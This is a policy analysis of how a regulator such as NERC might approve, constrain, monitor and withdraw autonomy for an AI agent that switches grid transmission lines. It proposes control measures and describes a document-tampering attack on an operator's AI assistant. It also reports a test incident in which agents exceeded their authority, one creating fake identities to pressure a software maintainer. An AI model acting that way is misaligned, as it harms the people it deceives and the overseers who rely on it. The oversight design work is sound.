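NERC and its regional entities register companies, set limits on how they run the grid, check their evidence and require them to fix failures. A body that approved AI autonomy would have to do much the same for individual agents. The rest of this section follows a hypothetical request through those tasks.

### A hypothetical request

Suppose a transmission company wants to let an AI agent switch lines to relieve overloads without asking an operator. The company bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on a third company's frontier model.

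Disconnecting a line can relieve an overload because it changes the paths the power can take. In this example, a plant sends 600 megawatts to a city along a northern and a southern route, and a cross-link joins them halfway. Each line can safely carry 350 megawatts.

| Line | Megawatts with the link closed | Megawatts with the link open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to northern substation | 360 | 300 |
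| Northern substation to city | 240 | 300 |
| Plant to southern substation | 240 | 300 |
| Southern substation to city | 360 | 300 |
| Cross-link | 120 | 0 |

With the link closed, two lines carry 10 megawatts too much. Opening it brings all four main lines within their limits. If it stayed closed, operators would have to lower the plant's output by about 17 megawatts and replace the power from elsewhere. An existing remedial action scheme cuts the plant's output if either route fails, so the grid can withstand that failure whether the link is open or closed. But if the agent opened one of the four main lines by mistake, the scheme would have to cut the plant's output by 250 megawatts at once.

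Engineers have studied this kind of switching since 1980, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026). The survey describes a 2016 study of PJM's network, which found that computed switching plans did better than plans based on operators' experience and advance studies, and which concluded that the technique was ready for use. The company should therefore explain why it needs an AI agent rather than conventional software. It might answer that the agent can also read maintenance notes and outage notices, and so handle situations that nobody programmed in advance, though that ability also makes the agent hard to approve.

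### Registering who is answerable

NERC could already hold the company responsible, because the company is a registered entity. NERC's data centre project is also a useful model for dividing the work. Registration staff defined which facilities pose a risk and who must deal with it, while the drafting team worked out how they should do so (NERC, 2026).

NERC would also need a register of agents. This agent's entry would list its site, vendor, model and version, the software it can use, and the actions it may take. Some AI use would escape the register. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), warns about "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or records. For example, an engineer might ask a public chatbot to check a switching plan.

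A named person should also take responsibility for the application. Thomas suggests that safety officers who sign off on frontier models could need a licence from the self-regulatory body. Similarly, a licensed engineer at the transmission company could sign the agent's application. The engineer would still work for the applicant, but could lose the licence for approving a weak case.

The approving body would find vendors harder to oversee. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises infrastructure companies to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain their products' AI features. It also says vendors should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The approving body could refuse any application if the vendor contract lacks such terms, which would help small companies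 that don't have the bargaining power to get them on their own.

### Defining the permitted actions

The N-1 rule and existing limits on line loadings would apply to the agent without change. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that the grid already works the way autonomous AI should, because operators must stay within fixed limits at all times, not just on average.

The body would also have to set limits on the agent's authority that are more precise than a level on a general autonomy scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales based on the tasks an agent can perform, the agent's role and the user's role.

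The same agent can be at different levels on these scales. The switching agent performs a single automated task, so it is at level 1 of 5 on a task-based scale. Feng and colleagues base their five levels on the user's role and would probably put the agent at level 4, where the user is an "approver" whom the agent consults only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5, the user can only watch or press an emergency off-switch.

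A list of permissions would be clearer. For example, the agent may:

- open or close the cross-link and three other named lines, one at a time;
- act only when instruments show an overload and the data from every affected line is current;
- act only if a separate program calculates that the grid will stay within its limits, both immediately and after the next failure;
- do nothing else without an operator's approval, and nothing at all during a declared emergency.

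Separate software has to block any command outside the list, because the agent might misread or ignore these limits if they were only written into its instructions. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes such a system used to operate cloud computing networks. Over eight months, the system governed more than 20 agents across hundreds of data centres. The agents completed over 1,400 tasks on their own and made no unauthorised changes.

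This is the closest published example of limited authority in live use, and it suggests that software can keep agents within their permissions. It doesn't show that the permitted actions were wise, because an agent authorised to open the cross-link could still open it at the wrong moment.

### Judging evidence before service

A body that approves AI autonomy could start from the review of remedial action schemes, in which a reliability coordinator studies what happens if a scheme acts wrongly or fails to act. The coordinator could examine the cross-link in the same way. But the coordinator could not test every situation in which a general-purpose agent might decide to open the link.

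Research on similar agents gives some idea of how they perform. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained a small OpenAI language model to choose lines to open after a utility had shut others off to prevent wildfires. They simulated 200 shutoffs on a standard test grid with 186 lines, then trained the model on some of the shutoffs and tested it on the rest. The model could open at most three more lines.

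Before training, half of the model's plans produced a grid for which the standard calculation found no workable set of voltages. Training cut the failure rate to below 10%. A simple neural network trained on the same examples failed less often, although it sometimes chose much costlier plans. A current frontier model might do better than the 2025 model tested, but the result is another reason to ask why the company wants a language model for this part of the job.

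Chehade and Zhu had the model propose plans but gave it no control. Other software checked each plan, and the system could do nothing if no plan passed. This division may answer the strongest official objection to the company's request. CISA states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The agent could propose a switch and leave a conventional program to decide whether it is safe. The coordinator could review that program much as it reviews a remedial action scheme, because the program's logic is fixed. The arrangement fails if the program works from wrong data, and doing nothing is safe only if an operator takes over before the line overheats.

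#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and companies in healthcare, car-making and other fields have since adopted it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The owner is supposed to maintain the case throughout the system's life. For the switching agent, part of it might look like this:

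| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot operate unlisted lines | Attempts by testers to make it do so | A second route to the switches that testers missed |
| The checking program rejects unsafe switches | Tests on thousands of simulated overloads | A wrong line rating in the program's data |
| An operator can take over in time | Simulator drills with certified staff | Several other alarms at the same moment |

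*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases assume a stable design and known ways of failing, which AI agents lack. It proposes reusable templates that link types of claim to suitable arguments and evidence, so that a company can update its case as the system changes. Templates could make applications easier to compare, but reviewers would still have to notice any danger the company left out.

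The evidence must also separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, Dziho (2026) trained a demonstration model to flag points on a small test network that were at risk of voltage problems. The model was right in 38 of 45 cases (84%) but missed 5 of the 21 points at risk. An application that gave only the overall accuracy would leave out the missed points, which matter more.

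#### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, software tools and setting. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, and argue in an "autonomy case" that the agent stays at or below that level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

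They also suggest measuring the level by having the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding human help in stages until it reaches a required score. The help it needed would determine its level. The transmission company would learn how much supervision the agent needs to do its job, but not whether the agent would respect a limit that made the job harder to finish.

A certificate therefore can't replace a safety case. An agent could reliably ask for approval at the right times and still recommend the wrong line. Feng and colleagues suggest that an autonomy case could form part of a safety case, which would suit this application well, but they report no trial of the certificates. Safety cases have long been used in other fields, but no regulator is publicly known to have used one to let an AI agent act alone on the grid.

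### Granting authority in steps

NERC's rule for remedial action schemes has one main decision point, when the coordinator lets a scheme enter service. An AI agent needs several such points, because tests cannot show everything about how it will behave. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to realistic systems that don't control anything live, and entering real operation only after enough testing.

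The company could then move up the four-step scale. At first the agent would report what it would have done, and operators would see this only after making their own decisions. If the company has 25 minor overloads a month, in a year the agent could build up the roughly 300 mistake-free cases that the earlier calculation required. That record would provide little evidence of how the agent would perform in storms, which is why the permission excludes emergencies.

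Next, the agent would recommend switching actions to operators. A high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the recommendations were good, because people who approve an agent's actions may slip into rubber-stamping, as Feng and colleagues warn. Engineers should check a sample of the recommendations independently. If the results were good, the agent could act after waiting two minutes for objections, and eventually alone.

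*Resilience Meets Autonomy* would allow higher autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. It reserves full automation mainly for routine operation and for stabilising equipment instantly. Relieving a minor overload might count as routine, but rerouting power around a damaged substation would not.

The agent may also change while its record accumulates. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, which researchers developed with operators from three kinds of infrastructure, recommends that operators and AI learn from each other, with operators continually refining the AI's behaviour. This should produce a better agent, but each refinement makes the earlier record less relevant. The company could release the refinements together twice a year, with new tests each time.

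### Requiring reports

The grid's practice of self-reporting and counting misoperations would transfer well. The company would report every switching action that caused an overload or broke a limit. It should also report every command the checking program blocked and each time an operator stepped in. A rise in blocked commands after a model update would be a warning before anything went wrong on the grid.

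Recent incidents outside the electricity industry suggest what the records need to contain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that its agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, according to a summary by Ampyx Cyber. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The tests involved hacking, so the 8% rate is weak evidence of how often a switching agent would exceed its authority. But the report shows that an organisation can publish a useful account of its own agents' misconduct.

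Without adequate records, an organization may be unable to tell whether an AI system was involved in an incident. RubyGems, which distributes software packages, removed more than 500 malicious packages after a campaign in May 2026. Outside researchers blamed AI agents, but RubyGems could not tell from its evidence whether agents were involved. CISA recommends giving an AI system an identity in the logs that differs from those of people and ordinary machines. The transmission company should do this so that investigators can tell whether a person, an AI system or an ordinary machine opened a line.

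### Investigating a failure

Suppose that eight months after the agent starts acting alone, a crew replaces a part on the line from the northern substation to the city. The new part lowers the line's safe capacity from 350 megawatts to 290. The crew mentions this in a maintenance note, but nobody updates the company's data. When the agent opens the cross-link, the load on that line rises from 240 megawatts to 300, and the line overloads.

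NERC's investigators would know how to handle the wrong rating, which led the checking program to approve an unsafe switch. But the company had justified buying the agent partly by its ability to read maintenance notes, so investigators would need to know whether the agent had seen this note.

Investigators could run the same version of the model on the same inputs, say 100 times, because an agent may respond differently each time. If the agent noticed the lower rating in 70 runs, the failure would reflect poor reliability rather than a single bug. The vendor must have kept the old version and the company must have kept the inputs for this test to be possible, so the body should make both a condition of approval. Nguyen and colleagues recommend tying AI companies' funding of outside evaluation to guaranteed access to their models, so that companies can't quietly withdraw either. Investigators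 would need a similar guarantee of access.

Someone might also have tampered with the note. Thapa and colleagues describe a grid operator whose AI assistant relies on manuals, incident tickets and vendor advice. An attacker alters one of those sources, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible, and a tired operator accepts it. Investigators would have to trace each document the agent used, as well as its commands to the equipment.

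### Reducing or withdrawing authority

The company would have to correct the violation under NERC's usual rules and might pay a penalty, but neither would stop the agent from repeating the mistake the same day. The agent's authority should therefore drop automatically after any switching action that overloads a line, for example from acting alone to only recommending actions. CISA advises companies to set thresholds at which they return to systems without AI. An operator should also be able to suspend the agent immediately, without justifying the decision first.

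The body should treat a change to a model as it would a failure until somebody reviews the change. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, any change to an agent's model, tools or setting can invalidate its certificate, though minor updates could get a faster review. That is stricter than NERC's configuration rule, which may not cover an update on a vendor's computers. The body would have to define "minor" by test results, because a small change to a model's code can have a large effect on its behaviour.

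Withdrawing approval can itself be risky. If the body suspended the same agent at thirty companies during a heatwave, their operators would suddenly have to do work they had not practised for months. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. Each company should have to keep enough trained staff to run without the agent, and to rehearse doing so. This would reduce the savings from automation, but the body would have little control if it could not safely withdraw its approval.

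### One model in several sectors

The agent's model might also help a gas company schedule its pipelines and a telephone company manage its network. A faulty update to the model could disrupt both companies as well as the transmission company. The gas company might deliver too little fuel to power plants while the telephone network dropped the data that the transmission company needs to monitor its lines. Thapa and colleagues point out that shared models create paths for failure that do not appear on a map of physical connections.

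Suppose three companies use the same AI model, and each company's AI has a 1% chance of failing seriously on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three on the same day is one in a million. If a tenth of each company's risk comes from a fault in the model that disables all three at once, the chance is about one in a thousand. In both cases, every company could truthfully report a 1% risk, so no sector's regulator would see the difference.

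A model could pass every release test and still be so widely used that a single faulty update would cause harm. Limiting the model's authority would reduce the damage, as would keeping some sites on a different model. Someone would also need a list of which model each site uses and the power to warn every sector when one reports a fault. That power should cover approvals in control rooms, whichever body decides on releases.

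### Three homes for the job

NERC could handle the transmission company's request under a new standard. A separate AI body could approve autonomy in every sector, or a government agency could issue the licences itself.

| | NERC with a new standard | Separate AI body | Government licensing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on the grid, weak on AI models | Strong on models, weak on individual sites | Would have to recruit for both |
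| Reach over model developers | Indirect, through utilities' contracts | Direct, if the law makes membership compulsory | Direct, if Congress grants it |
| Speed | Can start under existing law; a standard takes months or years | Needs a new law, then could move fast | Needs a new law, then normal government rulemaking |
| Failures across sectors | Would see only the grid | Could see all sectors | Could see all sectors if its remit is wide enough |

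NERC has the best claim to decide whether the company may open the cross-link, because the answer depends on local line ratings, neighbouring schemes and staffing, which reliability coordinators already study. Section 215 probably covers the agent as part of a control system. But NERC's regional staff may be reluctant to go this far. Dziho's presentation calls AI a tool, not a replacement for operators, and recommends fitting it into existing NERC frameworks. NERC would also have to hire people who understand AI models, and it could not make a developer hand over an old version of a model for an investigation.

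A separate AI body would know more about the model and could compare incidents across sectors, but site approvals would probably overwhelm it. If 300 infrastructure companies each asked for two permissions, and each review took a team four weeks, the body would need about 50 teams working for a year. Those teams would need to understand power lines, water treatment and gas pipelines as well as AI. Under Thomas's design, the body's members would be frontier developers, which have a commercial interest in their agents being used more widely.

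A government agency would avoid the legal doubts about private power, could order a developer to cooperate, and could handle secret information more easily. Nguyen and colleagues warn that any body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for spies. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory let an agency pay high salaries, charge the industry and skip the usual rulemaking delays, but says Congress has never given a direct regulator all these advantages. The president could dismiss the agency's leaders, so a licence might depend on politics.

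The tasks could be divided among several organisations. It would probably be most practical for NERC to write the standard, reliability coordinators to decide on individual agents, and a smaller cross-sector office to keep the register of models and investigate faults in them. When that office found a dangerous fault, it would notify NERC and its counterparts in other sectors, which would reduce the authority of every affected agent. Only Congress can give the office the legal power it would need to get logs and old versions from developers. Until it does, NERC could make access to them a condition of approval, and a company whose vendor refused would have to keep its operators in charge of the cross-link.
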